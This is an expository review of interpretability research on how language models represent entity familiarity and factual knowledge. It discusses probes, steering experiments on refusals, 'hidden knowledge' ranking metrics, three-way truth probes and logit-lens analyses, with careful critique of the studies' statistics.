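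An intermediate level of familiarity would explain this, but so would a second signal that responds to odd spelling. Brzezinka treats the AUROCs for distinguishing obscure names from invented ones as an upper limit on what spelling and plausibility contribute to the main result. In some models, the best layer also differed between comparisons, so the two margins may not reflect the same signal. The smallest model's score of 0.70 is about as high as shuffled labels can produce.

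### Familiar names and unreliable facts

The probe and dispersion results hardly change with model size, while the number of famous athletes for whom the answers are fully correct rises from 0 to 19 out of 42. Brzezinka concludes that familiarity and factual reliability are separate phenomena. A small model can evidently represent the footballer Robert Lewandowski as familiar and still wrongly state that he won a world championship.

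The contrast is probably less sharp than those counts suggest. Separating famous names from invented ones is so easy that even the smallest model scores near the maximum, which leaves no room to see familiarity grow. The correctness standard requires all five answers to be right, and a model that is right 80% of the time meets it only about a third of the time. The first judge, another language model, had no detailed instructions, and the software cut answers off at 64 tokens and counted unreadable verdicts as errors. Under a more lenient standard that still penalised significant invented achievements, the four models got 6, 16, 24 and 33 athletes right. Scores still rise with size, but "0 of 42" doesn't show that the smallest model has no knowledge of these people.

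A better test of the distinction is whether familiarity predicts errors among famous athletes. The results were inconsistent. In the largest model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.93, but only nine athletes in that comparison had wrong answers. In the smallest model, which had groups of 23 and 19 athletes, the probe scored 0.58, and shuffled labels can produce a higher score than that. With so few athletes, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

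Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, predicted errors with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. Those figures cover all 126 athletes, including the invented ones, so they aren't directly comparable with the probe's results on famous athletes alone.

The Bielik models almost never acted on their familiarity signal. Of their 2,520 answers about athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Google's Gemma-4-12B was given the same prompts and refused in all five samples for 28 of the obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones.

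### Ten levels of popularity

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) sampled the whole range of familiarity, because three groups of names can't show how it changes between the extremes. The new dataset covers athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category has 300 real Polish entities, divided into ten equal groups by their page views on Polish Wikipedia over a year. Each also has 60 invented names with about as many tokens as the real ones, for a total of 1,440 names.

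The twelve models come from four families. Bielik's developers trained it for Polish from the start, and PLLuM's developers gave models such as Llama 3.1 further training on Polish text. Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are multilingual models with no special emphasis on Polish. For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the three most popular groups from the invented names, then used it to score all the real names. For names in the training groups, Brzezinka used versions of the probe not trained on those names. The table gives the Spearman correlation between these scores and page views, averaged over the four kinds of entity, and the same correlation for dispersion.

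| Model | Probe | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| PLLuM 4B | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| PLLuM 8B | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The probe's correlation is between 0.28 and 0.57 for the seven models adapted to Polish, and at most 0.11 for the other five. Dispersion separates the two groups less cleanly, since its correlation is zero for PLLuM 4B, which is adapted to Polish, and 0.19 for Gemma-4 12B, which isn't. Among the Bielik models, the probe's correlation grows steadily with model size, but dispersion's doesn't.

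Size alone can't explain the pattern, because Qwen3 14B scores far below Bielik 1.5B. Brzezinka also measured two of the models that PLLuM was built from. The correlation rose from 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.28 in PLLuM 12B, and from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 in PLLuM 8B. The models in each pair share an architecture, a tokenizer and a size, so they are better evidence than the comparison between families. But PLLuM's developers also trained their models to follow instructions, so Polish text may not explain the whole increase.

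Correctness rose with popularity too. Brzezinka sampled five answers from each model about each of 240 real entities and used a language model to judge them. Bielik 11B's share of correct answers rose from 0.06 in the least viewed group of entities to 0.68 in the most viewed. A second judge, from another company's model family, agreed with about 90% of the verdicts it checked, and its verdicts showed the same trend. In the most viewed group, PLLuM 12B reached 0.43 and Qwen3 14B only 0.16. Gemma-4 12B's share stayed flat because the judge usually counted refusals as correct. On the questions Gemma did answer, its accuracy rose from 0 to 0.25.

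Each of these shares averages over about 24 entities, so a mixture could produce it.

### Other explanations for the gradient

Like the shares of correct answers, the average familiarity score could rise smoothly with popularity even if recognition were all-or-none. Suppose the model recognised none of the least viewed entities, all of the most viewed ones and a steadily rising share of those in between. The Spearman correlation between this on/off signal and page views would be 0.58, and Brzezinka measured 0.57 in Bielik 11B.

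The correlation therefore fits a switch and graded familiarity equally well. The spread of scores within a single popularity group would be more informative, because a switch should produce two clusters. Researchers would have to look at the probe's output before the logistic function, which pushes scores towards 0 and 1 and could create two clusters by itself.

Brzezinka had reason to expect a stronger relationship, because familiarity had an average correlation of 0.75 with page views in a pilot study with six models. But the pilot's 336 real entities were half famous and half obscure, with few in between. In that sample, a binary signal that was on for every famous entity and off for every obscure one would have a correlation of 0.87. Brzezinka reports that the relationship persisted among the famous entities alone. This is better evidence that familiarity rises by degrees, although a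 binary signal that was off for the less famous of these entities would produce the same result.

Brzezinka acknowledges that the probe's training also ties its score to popularity. The probe learned to separate popular names from invented ones, so it could use anything that popular names have in common. However, the probes for Gemma-4 and Qwen3 had the same training and showed almost no gradient, so the training can't produce a gradient unless the hidden states already differ with popularity.

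Spelling is harder to rule out as an explanation for the probes' success. A classifier that saw only short sequences of letters separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.786, while the probes in the largest model of each family reached 0.86 to 0.93. Brzezinka argues that this difference of 0.07 to 0.15 reflects more than the form of the name. That is plausible, but a model that has read a great deal of Polish may judge how natural a name looks much better than a simple letter-based classifier can. The before-and-after results have the same weakness, since further training on Polish text could improve a model's sense of Polish names as well as its familiarity with particular people.

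Spelling may also explain why the probes in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 separated real from invented names fairly well, yet gave real names scores that hardly varied with popularity. The probes seem more likely to have detected something about how Brzezinka made up the invented names than a switch in the model that marks entities as known or unknown. With such a switch, Qwen3 14B would have to mark entities as known even when their Wikipedia pages had no visitors in a year, although the model is usually wrong about the most popular entities.

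The wording of the question has less influence. Using the names from the first preprint, Brzezinka replaced the Polish question with an English one and left the entity's name unchanged. Probes trained on questions in one language kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC on questions in the other. When the test names were also new to the probe, Bielik's probes kept 98% to 100% and Gemma-4's kept 74% to 93%. English questions didn't strengthen the weak signal in Gemma-4, so difficulty with Polish questions is unlikely to explain it.

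The last objection is that popularity alone could explain why high familiarity scores and correct answers go together. Brzezinka tested whether familiarity still predicted wrong answers after accounting for page views and the kind of entity. It did in Bielik 11B (p = 0.013) and in Qwen3 14B (p < 0.001), although Qwen3 was mostly right about only 7 of the 240 entities, too few for much confidence. If the result holds up, the hidden states carry information about a model's knowledge that page views lack, but an on/off switch could carry that information as well as a graded signal could.

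Brzezinka adds that a rule based on the probe was better than one based on popularity at choosing which questions Bielik 11B should leave unanswered. But the printed scores are 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for popularity, and lower is better on this measure, so they favour popularity. The preprint is also inconsistent about its main result, since another passage leaves open whether familiarity predicts correctness beyond what page views predict.

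### Page views and training text

Page views on Polish Wikipedia may reflect the training data of Gemma-4 and Qwen3 less well than Bielik's. The page views also come from a recent year, after the models' training data ended. A weak correlation with page views could therefore mean that a model's familiarity with entities doesn't rise by degrees, or that page views rank the entities in the wrong order for that model.

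*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gives some idea of the error in using page views to estimate how familiar a model is with an entity. It compares page views with the average log probability that a model gives to the tokens of the entity's name. Across 22 models, the Spearman correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. Log probability is an imperfect measure of familiarity too, because a name made of common words can be probable even when the model is unfamiliar with the entity.

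Search result counts have similar limits. In *All Entities are Not Created Equal*, Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues (2024) compared the number of Google results for an entity with the probability that three models gave its name in context, and found correlations of 0.65 to 0.87. But the number of Google results had a correlation of only 0.58 with how often the same entities appeared in BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train some early language models.

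Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of entities in OLMo's training text and asked models to judge how popular those entities were. The judgments matched these counts more closely than they matched popularity on Wikipedia, especially when the models compared two entities at a time. The effect was strongest in larger models and held for rare entities, for which Wikipedia's figures are unreliable. If the same is true of Polish entities, page views would be least accurate in the lower popularity groups, where Brzezinka most needed to detect small differences. However, the study measured only the models' stated judgments, not their hidden states.

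### How exposure shapes hidden states

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, connected counts from the training text to hidden states. For some relations, a simple formula can approximate the model's many steps from a subject to an answer:

o ≈ Ws + b.

Here s is the hidden state at the subject's name in a middle layer, and o is the final hidden state, from which the model produces the answer. W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, both the same for every subject in the relation. One such formula might map musicians to their instruments, giving "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "guitar" for Cat Stevens. The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples per relation and then scaled W to improve the fit.

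To test a formula, researchers used it to edit a subject's hidden state so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The formula's causality score is the share of edits that worked. The researchers measured this score for 24 factual relations in OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J, and at eight points in the training of the OLMo models.

Causality rose with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training text (r = 0.82). The correlation was weaker for mentions of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the average count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B, and it made little difference how early in training this happened.

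The researchers describe these counts as thresholds, but their results don't show that anything changes abruptly at those counts. The score of 0.9 is a chosen cut-off on a continuous scale, and each data point represents a whole relation. A relation with an average count of 1,000 can include some pairs that appeared together 10 times and others that did so 10,000 times.

A model also doesn't need an accurate formula of this kind to recall a fact. When the prompt included examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although causality for that relation was only 44% and each star and its constellation had appeared together about 21 times on average. At one point in training, causality for a country's typical foods was 65%, but accuracy was only 42%. The formula measures how regularly a model represents a relation, which is related to how well the model knows the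 facts, but either can be higher than the other.

An experiment by Merullo and colleagues is more relevant to familiarity. They used how well the formula worked for individual facts to predict how often each answer had appeared in the model's training text. For relations left out of the fitting, about 70% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count, roughly 30 percentage points more than for predictions based on the model's output probabilities and accuracy. When they fitted the method to OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, 65% of predictions were that close, compared with 42% for output probabilities and 31% for always guessing the average.

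A model's hidden states therefore carry information that its answers don't reveal about how often an entity appeared in its training text. A signal with only two values could hardly support predictions ranging from tens to millions of mentions. The predictions are imprecise, though. Princess Diana's name appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the method predicted 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's.

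The method also did much worse at predicting how often a subject and its answer appeared together, which is a closer measure of exposure to the fact itself. Within OLMo, it was only slightly better than guessing the average. These results are better evidence for degrees of exposure to a name than for degrees of knowledge of a fact. Even for names, each prediction combines several measurements of a relation and its examples, so it doesn't directly measure a single familiarity signal that the model uses.

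### Steering familiarity up and down

Brzezinka also tested whether changing the familiarity signal changes a model's behaviour. The experiment used the 126 athletes from the first preprint and Gemma-4 12B, the only model in the main comparison that refused questions. Brzezinka calculated a familiarity direction at layer 30 by subtracting the average hidden state for obscure and invented athletes from the average for famous ones. Brzezinka then added this direction to that layer's hidden states, at 13 strengths, while the model read the prompt and wrote its answer.

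Without steering, the model refused to answer when asked about 24% of the famous athletes and 73% of the others. Steering it towards "unfamiliar" for the famous athletes raised the refusal rate step by step to 100%. Steering it towards "familiar" for the others lowered their refusal rate to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies instead. The strongest push Brzezinka reports for famous athletes was about 39% of the hidden state's length, and a push of about 13% was enough to end refusals for the others. Ferrando and colleagues had steered a smaller Gemma model with a push about twice the hidden state's length.

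As a control, Brzezinka added random directions of the same size, and these never caused a refusal. But at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, the random directions garbled every answer, so they can't show what an unrelated direction would do if it left the text readable. At lower strengths, some answers remained readable, and none of those was a refusal. The familiarity direction never triggered the automatic checks for empty, repetitive, non-Polish or jumbled text, though these checks don't measure whether an answer makes sense.

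Brzezinka also tested the direction on the same athletes used to calculate it. This probably matters little, because a direction calculated from some of the athletes separated the rest almost as well (an AUROC of 0.800, compared with 0.802 for the athletes used to calculate it). A greater limitation is that the direction contrasts famous people with both obscure and invented ones, so it may reflect popularity or spelling as well as familiarity. And because Brzezinka applied the direction throughout the answer, the experiment doesn't show that the model normally uses the signal it computes from the prompt to decide whether to refuse.

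With greedy decoding, the model either refuses or answers at each steering strength, so the refusal rate over 42 athletes depends on how many athletes' responses have switched. The smooth change in that rate therefore doesn't show that the decision is gradual for any one athlete. The table shows five invented athletes whose names give familiarity signals of 5, 8, 11, 14 and 17. The model refuses whenever the signal after steering is below 6.

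| Change in the signal | 0 | −3 | −6 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 5 | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Signal 8 | answers | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Signal 11 | answers | answers | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Signal 14 | answers | answers | answers | refuses | refuses |
| Signal 17 | answers | answers | answers | answers | refuses |
| Refusal rate | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

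The rate rises in equal steps, although no athlete's response changes more than once. Repeated sampling at intermediate strengths could show whether the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers for the same athlete. Brzezinka confirmed the results with five samples per athlete, but only at strengths where the model almost always or almost never refused.

In the table, the refusal rate rises gradually because the athletes start with different signals. If every famous athlete had the same "known" signal and the same threshold, the model would start refusing all of them at the same steering strength. The real curve suggests that the athletes differ in some way, and familiarity is a reasonable candidate. Before steering, dispersion separated the seven famous athletes that Gemma-4 refused to discuss from the others with an AUROC of 0.955.

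But the famous athletes may include both people Gemma-4 recognises and people it doesn't, since it answered fully correctly about only 7 of the 42. Its threshold for refusing may also vary between questions. In the larger dataset, it refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities, so refusal depends on more than familiarity. Steering also lets the experimenter set the signal to any strength. This shows how Gemma-4 responds to intermediate values, but the signal it computes without steering could still take only two values.

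## Whether the model ranks the right answer above wrong ones internally

A model can be familiar with a name without knowing a particular fact about the person or thing it refers to. Researchers can test for a single fact, without relying on what the model happens to write, by giving it a list of possible answers and measuring whether it favours the right one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues used this idea to define knowledge as a matter of degree. They used the definition to argue that models have "hidden knowledge", meaning facts they hold but don't reveal in their answers.

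### Knowledge as a ranking

The definition starts from a question q, its correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones. A plausible answer is the right kind of thing, such as a city when the question asks for a capital. Let Ω be the set of all pairs (a, ã) of a correct answer a and a wrong answer ã, and let S be any score that uses the model to judge an answer. Then

K_q = (number of pairs in Ω with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs in Ω).

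K is the average of K_q over all wordings of the question. K* is 1 if K is exactly 1, and 0 otherwise, so it records only whether the ranking is perfect.

Since K depends on the score, one fact can have several values of K. Gekhman and colleagues compared four scores. The first is the probability P(a | q) that the model writes the answer. The second is the nth root of that probability for an answer of n tokens, which keeps long answers from scoring lower just because of their length. The third, P(True), is the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct when asked, and it resembles a method from the 2024 fine-tuning study. The fourth comes from a linear probe trained on the hidden state that the model computes after reading the question and the answer. They call the probe's score internal and the other three external, because those three use only output probabilities. By their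 definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a significantly higher average K than every external score.

Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored the six candidate answers.

| Answer | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
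|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| K | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |

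Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so three of the eight pairs are in the right order. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which reduces the total to two. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", which counts as a failure. "Volvo" ranks above two, for a total of five. Only the probe orders all eight pairs correctly, which gives it a K* of 1.

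K doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so it can be perfect even when confidence is very low. The probe's highest score was 0.465, so a researcher who used a cut-off of 0.5 to label answers true or false would reject all six. "Volvo" scored only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group".

### Answers that rank first but never appear

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because such answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. For each question, the researchers collected one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. The reference answer was missing for 64% of questions, so they added it. They used a larger model to label which answers were correct, because exact matching would have missed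 60% to 81% of the correct ones, depending on the type of question. To save computing time, they used only one wording per question.

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, they gave the probe the model's correct greedy answer and a wrong answer sampled at a temperature of 2. They left out questions the model got wrong because a probe trained on those might learn to detect whether the model knows the answer rather than which answer is right.

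The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for all three models and all four relations. The gap averaged 40% (equivalent to K rising from 0.50 to 0.70), ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so models can often recognise a correct answer that they are unlikely to write.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2% when the researchers counted only questions where the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1% and had not sampled any other correct answer.

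Hidden knowledge of this kind is hard to use. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. The samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe selected a correct answer for only about half of those. If the reference answer had always been among the samples, the probe would have selected a correct answer for 32.0% of all questions.

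The probe also used information that the model lacks when it writes an answer, because it read a hidden state computed after the model had processed the candidate answer. The candidate could help the model recall the fact, which would mean that the model can recall it in some contexts but not in others.

### How a model without the fact would score

If a model has no information about a fact, each correct answer is as likely as not to rank above each wrong one, so K averages 0.5. With one correct answer and m wrong ones, the correct answer is equally likely to have any of the m + 1 ranks, so K is equally likely to take any of its possible values between 0 and 1. About 30% of facts the model knows nothing about would therefore have a K of 0.7 or more, so an intermediate K for a single fact is weak evidence that the model partly knows it.

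A perfect ranking is much more informative when the list is long, because the chance of getting one by luck is

P(K* = 1) = 1 / (m + 1).

Gekhman and colleagues counted 311,324 answers to the spouse questions, across the three models, that their judge had marked wrong when they checked it. This suggests that each list had about 245 wrong answers if the total covers only the 1,270 test questions, or about 220 if it also includes the questions set aside for tuning the probe. The counted answers must be distinct, though some may be different spellings of one name, because 1,000 samples per question would come to well over a million if repeats were included. With lists this long, a random ranking would put the right spouse first about 0.4% of the time.

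If every question had a list that long, a random ranking would put a never-sampled correct answer first in about 0.4% of the 56% of questions with no correct sample, or roughly 0.2% of all questions. The measured figure is 9%. But the lists vary in length. The Volvo question had only four wrong answers and two correct ones, so a random ranking would get all eight pairs right one time in 15. If the questions with no correct sample had just five wrong answers each, chance alone would produce the whole 9%. That explanation is unlikely because adding the reference answer raised the probe's average K* considerably for all four relations in all three models, including spouses, where chance could contribute very little.

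The way the researchers built the lists also puts P(a | q), one of the external scores, at a disadvantage. They included the reference answer on every list but added a wrong answer only if the model had written it. When the model doesn't know a fact, P(a | q) will therefore usually rank the reference answer near the bottom, and K will fall well below 0.5. This exaggerates the gap between the probe and P(a | q). It matters less for P(True), the best external score, which doesn't measure how likely the model is to write an answer.

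Gekhman and colleagues report averages of K and K*, which don't show how many individual facts lie between random and perfect ranking. If a model ranks the answers perfectly for 40% of facts and at random for the rest, its average K is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7. The average would also be 0.7 if every fact had a K of 0.7. The average K* would be about 40% in the first case and zero in the second, but real results could combine both patterns.

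A fact with a reliably high K might not be stored even weakly. Asked who Maren Oldervik's husband is, a model could guess from her surname that she is Norwegian and rank the Norwegian men on the list of candidates above everyone else. If most of the candidates are not Norwegian, it could reach a K of 0.9 without having stored any link between her and her husband.

### What the probe may be detecting

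A probe could also rank answers well by detecting a general quality that correct answers tend to share. Gekhman and colleagues argue that this is harder in their test than in the usual one, where a probe judges separate statements true or false. A probe can do well on separate statements by detecting how uncertain the model is, and a model can know that one answer is wrong without knowing which is right. Uncertainty about a question doesn't help to rank the answers, because it is the same for all of them. The researchers also used wrong answers that the model itself had generated, since a probe trained on unlikely fabrications might learn only which answers the model assigns high probability.

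Their training data didn't remove that risk completely. The correct examples were greedy answers and the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, so the correct ones were usually more probable as well. However, the probe sometimes gave the top rank to answers the model never writes, which a probe that had learned only to detect probable answers would put near the bottom.

A more serious alternative is that the probe favours familiar names. The reference answers all come from Wikidata and name real people or companies, while a model asked about an obscure person's spouse may well invent names. Brzezinka's experiments showed that hidden states distinguish well-known names from invented ones very clearly, so a probe could score better by preferring real people. Researchers could check this by adding the spouses of other people in the dataset to each list. Training also kept a greedy answer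 only if it matched Wikidata's wording exactly, which may have taught the probe to favour names written in that style.

The probe may instead detect how strongly the model associates two things, whatever the relation between them. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and much less whether the result is true. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is wrong, but it is drawing on a real association between the two. If it says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it probably has no such association to draw on.

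To separate these two kinds of error, they gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 sentences to complete. They then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers.

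| | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The probes easily detected errors that had little to do with the subject, but were only moderately better than chance at detecting errors associated with it. Fine-tuning also worked less well on associated errors. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. When they instead trained it on questions that had led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones.

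The two kinds of error differ partly because the researchers sorted them by how much the subject's name affected the output. But correct answers and associated errors also responded similarly when the researchers disrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token, and the sorting didn't use those disruptions. The researchers divided the errors at a cut-off on a continuous measure, so the results don't show that models have separate modes for recall and guessing.

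Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions, whereas *Inside-Out* ranks answers to the same question. Their finding therefore raises doubts about the probe in *Inside-Out* but does not refute it. Texts often mention married couples together, so a probe that detected only the strength of an association would often rank the right spouse first. It would fail if Oldervik had written all her operas with one librettist, whose name appeared beside hers more often than her husband's did. The Volvo example suggests that the probe detects more than association, because it ranked "BMW" fifth of six even though "BMW" dominated the model's output. But this is a single case, and a linear probe with thousands of weights may also learn patterns that the model never uses.

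### Preferring an answer without recalling it

Smaller models may also favour correct answers that they can't produce. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models sentences to complete about six kinds of fact, including capitals, company founders and book authors. All four GPT-2 models and the five smallest Pythia models tested (up to 2.8 billion parameters) failed to name any of the book authors. The researchers then compared the probability of the right answer with that of a random wrong one. Every model gave the right answer a higher probability at least 50% of the time for every kind of fact, which the researchers take as a sign that the models' parameters favour it.

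With two options, however, a model that knows nothing would also choose correctly 50% of the time. A score would have to reach about 54% on the dataset's 500 questions about authors, or about 57% on its 203 questions about founders, before luck became an unlikely explanation. A minimum of 50% therefore doesn't show that any particular small model did better than chance.

None of the nine models scored below 50% on authors, which is somewhat more telling. If each had been guessing independently, that would happen about once in 500 attempts. But they all answered the same questions, and models trained on similar text are likely to make similar guesses, so their results aren't independent. A model can also easily beat a random distractor by guessing the author's nationality. The result is compatible with weak knowledge of the authors, but ranking an answer above hundreds of the model's own mistakes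 is far stronger evidence.

### A third state besides true and false

Most truth probes place every statement on a single scale from false to true, including statements the model knows nothing about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes three classes instead. A statement is true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and neither if both kinds of support are too weak. The two kinds of support don't have to add up to 1.

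The table applies this to invented values, with 0.7 as the threshold for enough support. The single score is support for the statement divided by total support, as in Hofweber and colleagues' credence formula.

| Support for the statement | Support for its denial | Single score | Three-way label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | true |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | false |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |
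| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | neither |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.83 | neither |

The single score can't distinguish strong but conflicting evidence from almost no evidence. The three-way label can't either, and its "neither" class also includes weakly supported statements. Only experiments can show which of these conditions a probe has learned to detect.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained their probe on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. For the third class, they invented the names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They trained one linear classifier for each class in three steps:

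1. They fitted a classifier to all the tokens of each statement, to find those that best separate the class from the other two.
2. They marked the highest-scoring tokens as examples of the class, but only in the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".
3. They trained the final classifier on these marked tokens.

A further formula turns the three scores into probabilities. The probe then returns every label it can't rule out, so an uncertain case may get two. It is calibrated to include the right label at a chosen rate.

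The results, from 16 models with roughly 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, suggest that models do not represent statements about invented things as midway between true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested probes trained only on true and false statements, and counted a statement as "neither" when such a probe did not assign it exactly one label. If statements about invented things were in the middle, these probes should have classed most of them as "neither", but they often labelled them true or false with confidence. Probes trained on all three classes did much better, which is consistent with models representing "neither" as a separate state.

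The directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites either. On a scale where 1 means the two directions lie on a single line and 2 means they are fully independent, the three-class probe scored 1.93. A single true-false scale therefore can't capture everything the probe uses to judge truth, but the score doesn't show where unknown statements lie relative to the other two classes.

The separate state may reflect unfamiliarity with a name rather than ignorance of a fact. "Staakess" and "Marbate" are strange words, and a probe that detects strange words would also work on invented medicines. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that researchers still need to check whether invented statements resemble things a model doesn't know. They showed by steering that the "true" direction affects the probability of a correct word more than that of a random one, but they didn't run this test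 on the "neither" direction. Their data also has no category for real facts that a model recalls only some of the time. Such facts could lie anywhere between "neither" and "true", or fall into one class or the other.

### How an answer rises through the layers

Hidden states can also show how a model arrives at an answer. The usual method applies the calculation that turns the last hidden state into output probabilities to the hidden states of earlier layers. If h is the hidden state at some layer and E is the table of weights that gives every token a score, the probabilities at that layer are

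p = softmax(E h),

where softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) used this method on models that are now very old. They began with idioms such as "play it by ear", which a model can hardly complete unless it has memorised them, and then turned to facts. The medium-sized GPT-2 completed only 786 of 17,855 factual statements correctly. For those 786, the answer climbed close to the top of the ranking by about layer 16 of 24 while its probability stayed low. Its probability then rose quickly. For the other statements, rank and probability both improved gradually, without two distinct phases.

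The two groups differ in more than memory, because Haviv and colleagues tracked the token that the model eventually chose, and for the other 17,069 statements that token was wrong. Their comparison shows how correct and incorrect answers form, but not what happens to the correct answer when the model fails to give it. The curves are also averages, so a gradual rise could come from sudden rises at different layers for different statements.

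Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar late separation in much newer models. They gave each model a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. The probabilities of the memorised capital and the false one clearly differed only in the second half of the layers.

A correct answer can therefore rank high and still have a low probability. For example, it could be third among tens of thousands of tokens with a probability of one in 10,000, and 1,000 samples would probably miss it. This might explain the answers that *Inside-Out* found at the top of the probe's ranking. The model may promote them to candidates but never give them enough probability, although neither study tested this.

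### What the output keeps

Some of the information in the hidden states doesn't reach the answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much of it remains in the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. They gave pictures of coloured objects to three models that accept images and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained probes to predict other properties of the object. The table gives results for one of the models, LLaVA-7B.

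| What the probe could read | Accuracy for colour (chance 12%) | Accuracy for size (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 81% | 85% |
| The top two logits | 14% | 55% |
| Logits for all forms of "yes" and "no" | 41% | 65% |
| Roughly the top 30 to 40 logits | 78% | 70% |
| Roughly the top 500 logits | 81% | 83% |

The top two logits, which correspond to "yes" and "no", contain almost no information about the object's colour. A few hundred logits contain nearly as much as the hidden state, even though most of them belong to words the model would never write as a reply. Information is lost mainly when someone looks at only the most probable tokens or the answer.

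This complicates the claim about hidden knowledge, because the definition requires an internal score to beat every possible external one. A classifier trained on the logits would count as external, since it uses only the model's output. Gekhman and colleagues compared a trained probe with three external scores that involved no training. Part of their 40% gap may therefore reflect the benefit of training rather than a difference between what a model holds inside and what its output contains. Fedzechkina and colleagues studied details of an image in the prompt, which may survive in the logits better than stored facts do, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison with factual questions to find out. Neither result would explain the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples, since a better way of reading the logits would not make the model more likely to write them.

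## Facts that are stored but not recalled

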